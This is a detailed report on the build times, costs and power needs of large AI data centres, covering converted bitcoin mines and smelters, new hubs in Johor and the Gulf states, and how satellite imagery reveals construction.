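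Chips are the hardest purchase to replace. SpaceX could fill Colossus 2 with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors because it was a large customer and was allowed to buy them. In the worked example, if export controls delayed a haven's last chips until month 30, the full campus wouldn't be ready until month 33, however quickly the haven put up the buildings and found the power.

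## Converting cryptocurrency mines and industrial sites

A builder can avoid waiting for a grid connection by converting a site that already has one, usually a bitcoin mine. American mining companies have converted several since 2024, but the larger conversions took 20 months or more, which is no faster than the quickest new campuses. A mine in a small state could probably support an AI data centre of a few hundred megawatts. A gigawatt data centre would need the power supply of a larger industrial site, such as an aluminium smelter.

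### What a bitcoin mine has and lacks

A bitcoin mine is a warehouse or a field of shipping containers full of specialised computers. Their chips repeat one calculation, called a hash, trillions of times a second, and the owner earns bitcoin when a chip finds a result that the network accepts. The chips can't do anything else, so a company that converts a mine into an AI data centre has to replace all of them.

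The site itself is more useful. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, says the miners' two crucial assets are industrial land and plentiful cheap power. IREN's *Prince George* describes a converted mine in Canada with 50 MW of power, its own substation and two separate fibre routes on about 5 hectares.

Most of the rest is unsuitable. Smolaks notes that many mines have no standard racks, most have no batteries or generators, and some keep their machines outdoors with little more than a roof. Eisenband (2024), in *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center*, adds that the buildings and cooling are usually inadequate. According to Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI*, mines often depend on one or two power lines and a few transformers because an outage costs a miner only some revenue.

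Location rules out many mines too. Mining needs very little bandwidth, so owners could build far from good fibre lines. Core Scientific (2024), one of the largest American miners, assessed its sites by their distance from fibre and big cities and counted only about 700 MW of its 1,200 MW as suitable for AI.

Those 700 MW would power 500 MW of computing equipment. In a later contract, Core Scientific expected to get about 70 MW from 100 MW of mining infrastructure. Both ratios are close to the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for such companies. A campus with 1 GW of IT power would therefore need a 1.4 GW mine, which is probably bigger than any in operation.

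### A conversion from start to finish

The owner begins by designing the new halls, getting permits and ordering equipment. In the United States, chillers and switchgear take most of a year to arrive, so an owner who orders late loses much of the advantage of already having power. Meanwhile, the mine can keep earning money. The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026) reports that IREN plans to keep some miners running while it moves capacity to AI.

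Workers then remove the machines and either refit the building or build a new one beside it. An AI hall needs coolant pipes, pumps, chillers, new electrical distribution and floors that can carry racks weighing over a tonne each. More cautious owners also add protection against outages. For example, Applied Digital, another former miner, designed a 100 MW AI building in North Dakota with two utility feeds and 1.36 million litres of stored chilled water. If the water warms by 10 °C, it can absorb 100 MW of heat for about nine minutes, long enough to restart the cooling after a power cut.

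The last steps are installing the racks and testing everything under load. Companies don't publish a breakdown by stage, so the times below combine dates from two Core Scientific sites, Denton in Texas and Marble in North Carolina, with rough estimates for the other stages.

| Stage | Time | Cost per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Design, permits and first orders | About 3–6 months (estimate) | Included in construction |
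| Removing the mining machines | Weeks per building (estimate) | Small |
| Construction, power and cooling | 7 months to the first 8 MW and 20 months to 262 MW at Denton | $11–12 million |
| Installing the chips | 2–3 months per building, overlapping with construction (estimate) | About $29 million |
| Testing and handover | Around 2 months for the last hall at Marble | Included in construction |

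The construction cost is Core Scientific's estimate for the sites it is preparing for the chip maker AMD, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. It is almost the same as Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for AI data centres in general. The chip cost comes from IREN's contract with Microsoft, for which IREN is spending $5.81 billion on 200 MW of AI processors.

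Converting a mine saves very little money. A mine costs $300,000 to $800,000 per megawatt to build, excluding the mining machines, according to CryptoNewz (2025). Even if the new owner could reuse all of it, the saving would be at most 7% of the cost of building an AI data centre.

Refitting an existing building may be cheaper. Core Scientific has scheduled a $110 million refit of a building at Denton from September 2026 to May 2027, which Epoch AI expects to add about 20 MW (*CoreWeave Denton TX*). The work would take nine months and cost about $5.5 million per megawatt, although the price may leave out the cooling and electrical equipment outside the building.

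### Promised and actual dates

CryptoNewz claims that miners can convert a site in less than a year. The larger conversions haven't been that quick.

| Conversion | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, several sites | 200 MW by mid-2025 | 120 MW at the start of 2026, 243 MW by early May |
| Core Scientific, Marble | About 70 MW in the second half of 2025 | 65 MW in May 2026 |
| IREN, Childress | 200 MW by the end of 2026 | 50 MW in August 2026, with most of the rest due from late December |
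| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | All leased capacity by the end of 2026 | 102 MW by the end of September, with one building due in early 2027 |

Core Scientific's record is the most informative because the company reports how many megawatts its customer is paying for. In June 2024 it agreed to convert several mines for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, and promised the first 200 MW within about a year. It later added 112 MW due in the first half of 2026, and the total grew to 590 MW. As late as autumn 2025, it planned to have 250 MW ready by the end of the year, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, but it had less than half of that.

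AllMind's *CORZ Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives 243 MW for the spring, so the first 200 MW arrived 19 to 23 months after the contract, six to ten months late. Delivery then sped up, and Core Scientific (2026) was billing for 485 MW at the end of September. It expects to deliver the last 100 MW or so by early 2027.

The five sites reached a combined 485 MW in 28 months. The Abilene campus, which Crusoe built on open land, reached 618 MW 28 months after land clearing. Abilene already had its substation, so Crusoe had most of the advantage that a mine's grid connection gives a builder.

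The conversion at Denton, the biggest of the CoreWeave sites, needed so much concrete that it wasn't very different from building a new data centre. Work started there in November 2024. Texas records describe a conversion of the existing buildings, but Core Scientific also planned to build around the old mine. Rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days in summer 2025, which delayed completion by several months, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Half the campus had power by December 2025, and all seven buildings were running by July 2026.

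Core Scientific also missed its target date at Marble by at least four months. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* dates the announcement to June 2024 and the full handover to May 2026, so delivering 65 MW took nearly two years.

IREN signed its Microsoft contract in November 2025 and delivered the first 50 MW at Childress, Texas, nine months later, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). It expected to deliver three more 50 MW blocks by the end of the year. In November 2026, it postponed a revenue target that depends on this work to January or February 2027. Its co-chief executive, quoted in Kollmann's *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*, blamed a design change requested by a customer and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026), a German report, identifies the customer as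 Microsoft. IREN already owned its grid connection, but this did not prevent the short delay.

TeraWulf is converting its Lake Mariner mine in New York State. At the end of September 2025, the site had 245 MW of mining capacity and 22.5 MW of AI capacity, and the company had leased out more than 520 MW for delivery in phases through 2026 (TeraWulf, 2025). A year later, 102 MW was earning rent and another 336 MW was under construction, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). These later figures total only 438 MW, probably because they count only IT power. TeraWulf had delivered less than a quarter of that total with three months left in the schedule.

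### Factories, smelters and retired power stations

Lake Mariner was a coal-fired power station until it closed in 2020. TeraWulf started mining cryptocurrency there in 2022, and the site got its first AI chips about five years after the coal plant closed. Lines that once carried hundreds of megawatts out of a power station can carry a similar amount in, as long as other stations have power to spare. The old turbine hall is of little use, and clearing it can be slow if it contains asbestos.

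Reusing a power station doesn't guarantee a fast build. Google announced in 2015 that it would put a data centre at Widows Creek, a coal plant in Alabama that was about to close, but didn't start construction until 2018, probably because it was in no particular hurry.

A factory can also provide a usable building, as the Electrolux plant did for Colossus 1. Google bought a closed paper mill at Hamina, Finland, in 2009 and opened a data centre there in 2011. It reused the mill's seawater tunnel for cooling, so it didn't need to build chillers. But most factories draw only a few megawatts or tens of megawatts, so their electrical equipment is far too small for a modern AI campus.

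Aluminium smelters are the exception, since making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh. A smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws:

500,000 × 14 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 800 MW

At a peak PUE of 1.4, this would support about 570 MW of IT power. A smelter also runs day and night, so the local grid already supplies a constant load. The builder would keep the substation and the land but would need new distribution equipment, because a smelter converts its supply to direct current at a very high amperage. Construction would probably cost about $11–12 million per megawatt, as at a cryptocurrency mine.

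Early in 2026, TeraWulf bought the idle Hawesville smelter in Kentucky, which appears to be the site of its Justified campus. Anthropic has leased 401 MW of IT power at Justified, and TeraWulf expects to deliver the first phases in late 2027. That would be a little under two years after the purchase, about as long as the mine conversions took.

### How much small states could convert

Mining companies have also built in small and poor countries with cheap electricity. The figures below are approximate, and some are several years old. The last column shows the largest site's power divided by 1.4.

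| Country | Mining capacity | Largest site | Possible IT power there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | About 600 MW | Jigmeling, 500 MW | 360 MW |
| Paraguay | Several hundred MW | Yguazú, 200 MW | 140 MW |
| Kazakhstan | About 1 GW at its peak in 2021, less since | Ekibastuz, 180 MW | 130 MW |
| Ethiopia | About 600 MW | Around 100 MW | 70 MW |
| Iceland | 100–150 MW | Tens of MW | Under 70 MW |

Jigmeling, which the Singapore company Bitdeer developed, is the only one of these sites that could hold several hundred megawatts of AI equipment. At the power per chip of Nvidia's GB200, 360 MW would run about 165,000 chips, or 420,000 H100 equivalents. This is more than Denton has, but well under a third of Colossus 2. Bhutan gets its electricity from rivers that run low in winter, when the country imports power from India, so the site might have to reduce its operations for months or rely on imports.

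The other countries have similar problems. Kazakhstan cut off power to its cryptocurrency miners in January 2022 because it was short of electricity. Ethiopia's cryptocurrency mines are spread over many sites, and a training run split between them would need fast fibre links. Paraguay is probably the best candidate of the four, because the Itaipú dam gives it a large and fairly steady supply of electricity.

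Miners outside North America have started with small conversions. HIVE, which owns Yguazú, is converting a 32 MW mine at Boden in Sweden to house about 2,000 Nvidia processors, according to *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026). If these were GB200s, they would need only 4 or 5 MW.

Aluminium smelters could provide much more power than cryptocurrency mines. Iceland's largest smelter draws over 500 MW, several times as much as all the country's mines combined. Mozambique's Mozal smelter used about 950 MW, and its owner planned to stop production in March 2026 because it couldn't agree on a price for electricity. Bahrain's smelter makes around 1.6 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes over 2.5 GW, mostly from its own power plants. Shutting down a little over half of it could free 1.4 GW for a frontier campus without any new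 turbines. Bahrain's government could order this by decree, but the country would lose a major export.

### What a conversion hides

A builder who takes over a mine doesn't need to clear new land or apply for a new grid connection. The site's total power demand may hardly change, since a 100 MW mine becomes a data centre that also draws 100 MW. Demand falls while the halls are empty, but an owner can limit this by converting one hall at a time.

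The end of mining is easy to see if the owner is a listed company. IREN's average computing rate fell in a year from 45.3 to 8.8 quintillion hashes a second. If its machines used about 15 joules per trillion hashes, it had switched off roughly 550 MW of mining equipment. A state-owned miner could keep such figures private, and the bitcoin network's total rate would not reveal the closure of a 500 MW mine. The rate would fall by around 3%, which is too little to distinguish from its normal variation.

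The new cooling plant is harder to hide. Converting Jigmeling to dense liquid-cooled racks would take roughly 215 chillers at the ratio used in Colossus 2's early phase, or rows of simpler fans in cold weather. It would also take about 2,300 racks, plus pumps, pipes and switchgear. Trucks would have to deliver all this to a site that previously needed little more than replacement mining machines.

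Backup generators are a less reliable sign. Creative Strategies reports that AI data centres often install 1.2 to 2 times as much backup generation as the computers need, and Epoch AI marks backup power on its satellite map of Denton. But where the grid is reliable, clusters of AI chips often have too few diesel generators to carry the full load, according to Analysys Mason (2026).

An air-cooled conversion would leave fewer traces. IREN has more than 23,000 AI processors installed or on order for Prince George, which still uses air cooling. Air cooling works for less dense racks, which a patient builder could accept to avoid rows of chillers. These racks would take up more floor space and need longer connections between chips, which make training less efficient.

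Outsiders have followed the American conversions closely, relying heavily on information from the companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis says it identified Core Scientific's delay before CoreWeave reported its results in November 2025. CoreWeave then told investors that a developer was behind schedule, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI's dates for Denton come largely from earnings calls and Texas building records. Epoch AI has only two high-resolution images of the site, and the earlier one appears to date from February 2026, nine months after the first AI chips started running. Analysts could have bought images sooner if they had had a reason to look at an old bitcoin mine.

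## Growth of capacity in Johor, the Gulf states and other new hubs

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021 and probably has more than 600 MW now. The Gulf states have announced much bigger projects but completed far less capacity. The fastest large campus in these hubs is on course to take about as long to build as OpenAI's site at Abilene, and none has been built nearly as fast as xAI's site in Memphis.

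As in the United States, announcements do not reliably show how much capacity exists. The credit-rating agency Fitch notes that much of the capacity announced in the Asia-Pacific region is still being planned.

### Johor

Johor's boom is partly a result of scarcity in Singapore, Southeast Asia's digital hub, which imports both water and power (Fortune, 2025). When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, Johor had cheap land close to the same customers.

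Singapore is still short of space. It recently awarded 200 MW of new capacity, far less than bidders requested, and has only 25 MW under construction. Fitch counts 207 MW of planned capacity there and 2,486 MW in Malaysia, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*.

The best record of Johor's growth covers only one company, DayOne. It is based in Singapore and began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. DayOne's largest site is an AI campus at Nusajaya.

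| Date | DayOne's operating capacity in Johor | Share at the Nusajaya AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 120 MW | 50 MW |
| January 2026 | 390 MW | 240 MW |
| October 2026 | About 620 MW (estimate) | 473 MW (estimate) |

The October total is the January figure plus the capacity of four new Nusajaya buildings, assuming that DayOne opened nothing else. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses the buildings' appearance in April to infer that they are now running, allowing three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity. If the work took longer, DayOne's total could still be closer to 390 MW.

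The research firm BMI counts 926 MW of data centre capacity operating in Malaysia, 2.0 GW under construction and 3.1 GW planned, according to *AI需求强劲 柔佛成马国数据中心龙头*, a report in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. BMI attributes 4.1 GW of the total to Johor but doesn't split that figure by stage. If Johor's capacity were divided between stages in the same proportions as the country's, the state would have about 630 MW operating, 1.4 GW under construction and 2.1 GW planned. Its operating capacity is probably higher, because DayOne alone may account for nearly all of that 630 MW and several other companies run data centres there.

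### Limits on Johor's growth

Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to take about 40% of Johor's electricity and 31% of Malaysia's by 2035, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*. Sites that need more than 100 MW already face a new tariff, and the energy minister is considering a "user-pays" system that would charge large consumers more and protect households. He hasn't announced rates or a start date.

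In 2024 Johor set up a committee to vet data centres, and it rejected nearly 30% of the applications it received in its first months. In late 2025 the state stopped approving the kinds of data centre that use the most water. Fitch reports that the Malaysian authorities have tightened their requirements on power efficiency, water use and renewable energy. According to BMI, some developers are considering Thailand and Vietnam instead.

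A developer now needs a supply agreement with the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, as well as approval from a federal task force. Empyrion Digital, a Singapore company, obtained both for a 200 MW campus, in TechNode Global's words "despite Malaysia's national data center moratorium". The utility initially allocated the campus 145 MW. The campus's 40 MW first phase has slipped from the last quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to w.media's *Empyrion Digital tops out Phase 1 of maiden data center in Johor*.

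"Moratorium" seems too strong, because the task force had approved 27 projects by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor, according to a Lowyat.NET report, *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia*. BMI says that most large AI projects proposed since 2024 have received approval, so the refusals may have mainly affected smaller sites or those that use more water. Only one of the 27 projects was operating, which suggests that most of the effect of these approvals is still to come.

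### The UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is planning a 5 GW campus on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Press reports often confuse the campus with its first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Only the first 200 MW of that cluster, in two buildings of 100 MW each, is clearly past the planning stage.

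| Date | Operating | Under construction | Announced but not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 5 GW |
| November 2025 | 0 | 200 MW, partly built | 4.8 GW |
| About May 2026 | 0 | 200 MW, both buildings enclosed | 4.8 GW |
| Late November 2026 | 0 | 200 MW, due in December | 4.8 GW, layout under review |

Work on Stargate UAE began within a month of the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the first land clearing to 9 June 2025. But OpenAI and Emirati officials had already started discussing chips and energy in 2023, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026).

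Outsiders can't easily tell how close the first 200 MW is to opening. Greg Jasmin, an executive at the builder, Khazna Data Centers, said in August that the company would hand over capacity to customers during 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that the first phase was almost finished. But later that month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear.

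Epoch AI expects the two buildings in Abu Dhabi to open in December, but its only high-resolution image of the site is more than a year old. It bases the date partly on a similar Emirati data centre in Ajman, which is more than a year late. A delay of a few months in Abu Dhabi would therefore not be surprising. Epoch's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

Khazna's other sites are smaller. The company had about 300 MW operating in the UAE in August and almost 370 MW under construction or being commissioned, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The second figure may include the 200 MW at Stargate UAE, so adding it to Stargate's capacity could count the same buildings twice. The UAE's data centres used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 340 MW, which is reasonably consistent with Khazna's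 operating figure.

The UAE doesn't have enough spare generation for the whole 5 GW campus. At full load, the campus would use 44 TWh a year, a quarter of what the country consumed in 2025. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres. Another project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027.

The gas plant's $980 million financing is equivalent to $980 per kilowatt, about a third of recent American quotes for a complete plant. The companies behind the plant may have secured their turbines before prices rose, or the financing may not cover the full cost.

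### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain is a state-controlled AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns 51%, and the national oil company, Aramco, bought the other 49% in November 2026. Humain aims to have 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

What it is building is much smaller:

- At Oxagon on the Red Sea, Humain and its partner DataVolt began work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus around the start of September 2026, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports. The first customer should get capacity in phases from the last quarter of 2027.
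- In Riyadh, a 16.2 MW first phase is due 16 months after the contract award, with a later expansion to 50 MW.
- A separate agreement covers up to 250 MW with a Saudi technology company, Al Moammar Information Systems. It began issuing work orders in October.

Even if all of this opened on time, it would total about 366 MW, little more than a fifth of the 2027 target. Humain may have other capacity in progress and could rent more, but it looks very unlikely to reach 1.7 GW by the end of 2027.

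Several of its best-known projects are at an even earlier stage. A 100 MW data centre in Riyadh was still out to tender in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes a 6 GW campus for which Humain has brought in a contractor early, which usually means before the design is complete. Humain also plans a 500 MW site with xAI.

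There is no comparably firm figure for the capacity Humain already operates. Its latest deal with Nvidia gives a sense of scale, starting with 14 MW in the last quarter of 2026 and another 70 MW from mid-2027.

Building in Saudi Arabia doesn't seem to be much cheaper than in the United States. The 16.2 MW contract is worth about $200 million, or $12.3 million per megawatt, and the 100 MW tender about $10 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure for construction is $12 million per megawatt. These figures may not cover the same work.

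### What the 2026 war did

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and on 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region.

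Khazna says that its own data centres kept running throughout the war and that the war didn't delay work at Stargate UAE. It explains that hundreds of pieces of equipment had already reached the site and were in weatherproof storage, so the buildings could go up while shipping was disrupted. That is plausible, but Khazna wants customers to believe that it can deliver, and nobody independent has confirmed that there was no delay.

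In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The location, which hadn't been public before then, is near an air base that hosts American troops.

The war has changed the plans for the rest of the campus more than those for the first phase. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the 5 GW would probably be spread over a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering building some data centres underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The new design also includes air defences and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is going ahead as planned but the details are under continuous review. Reuters couldn't establish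 how close officials were to a final decision.

Dispersal would weaken some of the UAE's advantages. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling plant, and long links between sites can make training less efficient. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and anti-drone systems would reliably withstand a long campaign by cheap drones, and an attacker could hit the power supply instead. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened data centres across the region if the fighting resumed.

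The war hasn't ended the Gulf's building boom. Saudi Arabia started work at Oxagon after the strikes, and foreign customers are still signing up. But the war may well make insurance and finance more expensive for projects that are still being planned.

### Batam, Norway and India

The Indonesian island of Batam, about 20 km from Singapore, is a data centre hub like Johor but smaller. Oracle has 72 MW of IT power operating there, with computing capacity equal to 84,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*.

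Norway attracts builders with cheap hydroelectric power and a cold climate. In July 2025 the developers Nscale and Aker announced a 230 MW site near Narvik, in the far north, with a possible 290 MW to follow. Google announced a larger project in India in October 2025, saying it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam. These are announced sizes and don't indicate how quickly the developers can build.

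### How the hubs' speed compares

Small sites open sooner, so the table compares four campuses at a similar size. It shows how long each took to go from land clearing to roughly 200 MW of IT power.

| Campus | Land clearing | Capacity reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 8 months |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | 200 MW, projected for December 2026 | 18 months |
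| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 206 MW, December 2025 | 19 months |
| DayOne Nusajaya | June 2023 | 240 MW, January 2026 | 32 months |

Construction in Abu Dhabi will be about as fast as in Abilene if the two buildings open on time. Nusajaya started much more slowly but then sped up, adding about 420 MW in the 21 months to October 2026. That is 20 MW a month, compared with an average of 27 MW a month over Abilene's whole construction. Humain's Riyadh project is due to have a fifteenth of the power capacity of the first phase of Colossus 2 and to take twice as long to build.

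Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest countries at getting power to a data centre, despite its queues. Johor grew quickly mainly because many companies built there at once. A hub's total capacity can therefore rise steeply without any one campus being built in record time, which matters to anyone worried about how quickly a single campus could be built.

Malaysia's electricity system helped make that growth possible. It had spare generating capacity when the boom began, and in 2023 Tenaga Nasional introduced a fast track, promising data centres a supply within 12 months instead of the usual three years or more. One utility serves the whole of peninsular Malaysia, so developers didn't have to negotiate with several network companies.

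In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National considers this coordination a bigger advantage than the energy itself, and the early start in Abu Dhabi supports that view. Saudi Arabia has made 211 plots of land available to Humain, and its National Infrastructure Fund is lending up to 1.4 billion riyals ($370 million) for substations and grid links. This infrastructure is meant to support up to 1 GW of future IT power, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. So far, the state's help has advanced Humain's plans more than its operating capacity.

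Local opposition to data centres came late in Malaysia. The country's first public protest against one took place in Gelang Patah, Johor, where residents complained about dust and worried about their water. In July 2026, a developer's plans in Kota Damansara, near Kuala Lumpur, went on hold after neighbours objected to the expected noise, heat and traffic. Weaker local opposition has been one of Malaysia's advantages over the United States, and the country may be losing it.

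### Foreign chips, builders and customers

All the hubs depend on foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. Nusajaya appears to use Nvidia H100s and B300s, and Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 processors. Deliveries to the Gulf need American export approval. In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres.

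Reported agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can obtain 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. At 2.17 kW each, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would need about 92,000 chips. The chips that Humain plans to install from 2027 need about 3.3 kW each (70 MW ÷ 21,000). If Stargate UAE used those chips for its other 800 MW, it would need another 240,000. The full gigawatt would therefore require more than three years of deliveries, so chip supply could delay the campus even if the buildings were ready by January 2028.

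The builders and their funding often come from abroad too. Singapore's Keppel and China Huashi worked on the Falcon data centre in Johor. An Egyptian-Indian joint venture is building the 16.2 MW site in Riyadh, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026).

DayOne has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) for Johor, including 15 billion from seven banks in October (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). At $12 million per megawatt, this would cover the buildings and power equipment for about 610 MW of capacity, but not the chips. Another Singaporean operator, STT GDC, has arranged up to $1.37 billion for a 166 MW campus (The Independent Singapore, *STT GDC secures US$1.37 billion green financing for Johor data centre campus*).

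Malaysia is trying to give local companies more of the work on its data centres. The federal task force requires at least 30% local content. The Independent Singapore's *Lee Ting Han calls for stronger local supply chains* describes a Johor minister asking developers to help local companies learn to supply and maintain power and cooling equipment. His request suggests that foreign firms still do much of the specialised work.

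How much gets built also depends on foreign customers. Humain says it will secure tenants before expanding and use their contracts to attract finance. Its first customer at Oxagon, the Dutch company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement, for up to 50 MW (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*). A further 50 MW of the Nvidia order is for an American client that Humain hasn't named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The UAE's campus similarly relies on OpenAI.

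The growth was very public because companies that want tenants and loans have to advertise. The American and Emirati presidents both attended the launch in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). DayOne published its operating capacity, and Epoch AI used an archived copy of DayOne's website to date the first Nusajaya buildings.

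Some basic facts are still not publicly available. Since the strikes, the public directory Data Center Map has withheld the addresses and coordinates of data centres in parts of the Middle East from non-subscribers, according to its *Stargate UAE* entry. Epoch AI ranked Nusajaya fifth in the world by IT power in early November, before Meta's Prometheus overtook it, but still lists the owner of the chips there as unknown.

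## What satellite images show

Data centre growth in Johor and the Gulf states was easy to follow partly because the companies there wanted publicity. A haven might announce nothing, and outsiders would then rely much more on satellites. Analysts who know where a frontier campus is can watch it from the time the land is cleared and usually estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4. Finding an unannounced campus is harder, and images don't show whose chips are inside or what they are computing.

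### What each kind of satellite can see

An image's *resolution* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m. At that resolution, the former factory that houses Colossus 1 fills about 700 pixels, but one of Google's 5.5 m cooling fans fills a quarter of a pixel. In a commercial image at 30 cm, the same fan is 18 pixels across. The figures below are typical, but individual satellites vary.

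| Type of image | Resolution | How often | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | Every 2–5 days, depending on latitude | Cleared land, new roofs |
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | On order, often daily in clear weather | Cooling units, generators, substations |
| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | About 20 m | Every 6–12 days | New buildings, even under cloud |
| Commercial radar | 25 cm–1 m | On order, day or night | Shapes of buildings and large equipment |
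| Free thermal infrared (Landsat) | 100 m | Every 8 days | Large warm areas |
| Commercial thermal infrared (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | On order, from one satellite | Which buildings and equipment are warm |

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they cannot photograph a site at night or through cloud. Cloud is a small problem in the Gulf and a bigger one in rainy Johor. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A single recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

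Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, which lets them work through cloud and in the dark. Radar images are harder to interpret than optical images, and the Federation of American Scientists treats their use on data centres as a subject for future research. Thermal sensors measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces. They can work at night but not through cloud.

Analysts get images of a site much less often than satellites could take them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a study of a campus in Inner Mongolia, has only seven high-resolution images of a site where work began in 2023. A government worried about a particular site could presumably order one every week.

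### From cleared land to cooling towers

A data centre passes through visible stages: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show the clearing and the roofs. Sharper images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may also show where the rows of racks will go.

Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each for its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, satellite images showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that suggested a data centre. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 showed the outline of the site and the start of a road, which fits Khazna's announcement the next day that it had broken ground.

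Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The company had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

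Cooling equipment is the best clue to a building's purpose, but it appears late in construction. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI records three cooling towers at the site's second building on 29 July 2024 and judges that the building was running by 19 November. At the third building, two towers had fans by 21 October 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it opened at the end of June 2026. An analyst who waited for the towers would have had about four months' warning for the second building and eight for the third. At Colossus 2, which xAI built much faster, the warning would have been six weeks.

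### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, data centres and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs. A warehouse usually has loading bays and trucks along its edges. To identify a data centre, Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- **Cooling units**, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof. In some images the fans look like dark holes.
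- **Backup generators**, which are narrower boxes without fans, set in a regular row beside the building. Gas turbines for the main supply are larger and have cylindrical exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with transformers, metal frames and cables. In China and the Gulf it is often indoors, though cables may still be visible outside.

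A cold store has cooling units, a hospital has generators and a steelworks has a substation, but few buildings need all three on the scale that a large data centre does.

The combination can still be misleading. A nearby substation may serve a different customer, and the power plant may be kilometres away. A haven built without backup generators, as Meta's tents were, would also lack one of the main clues.

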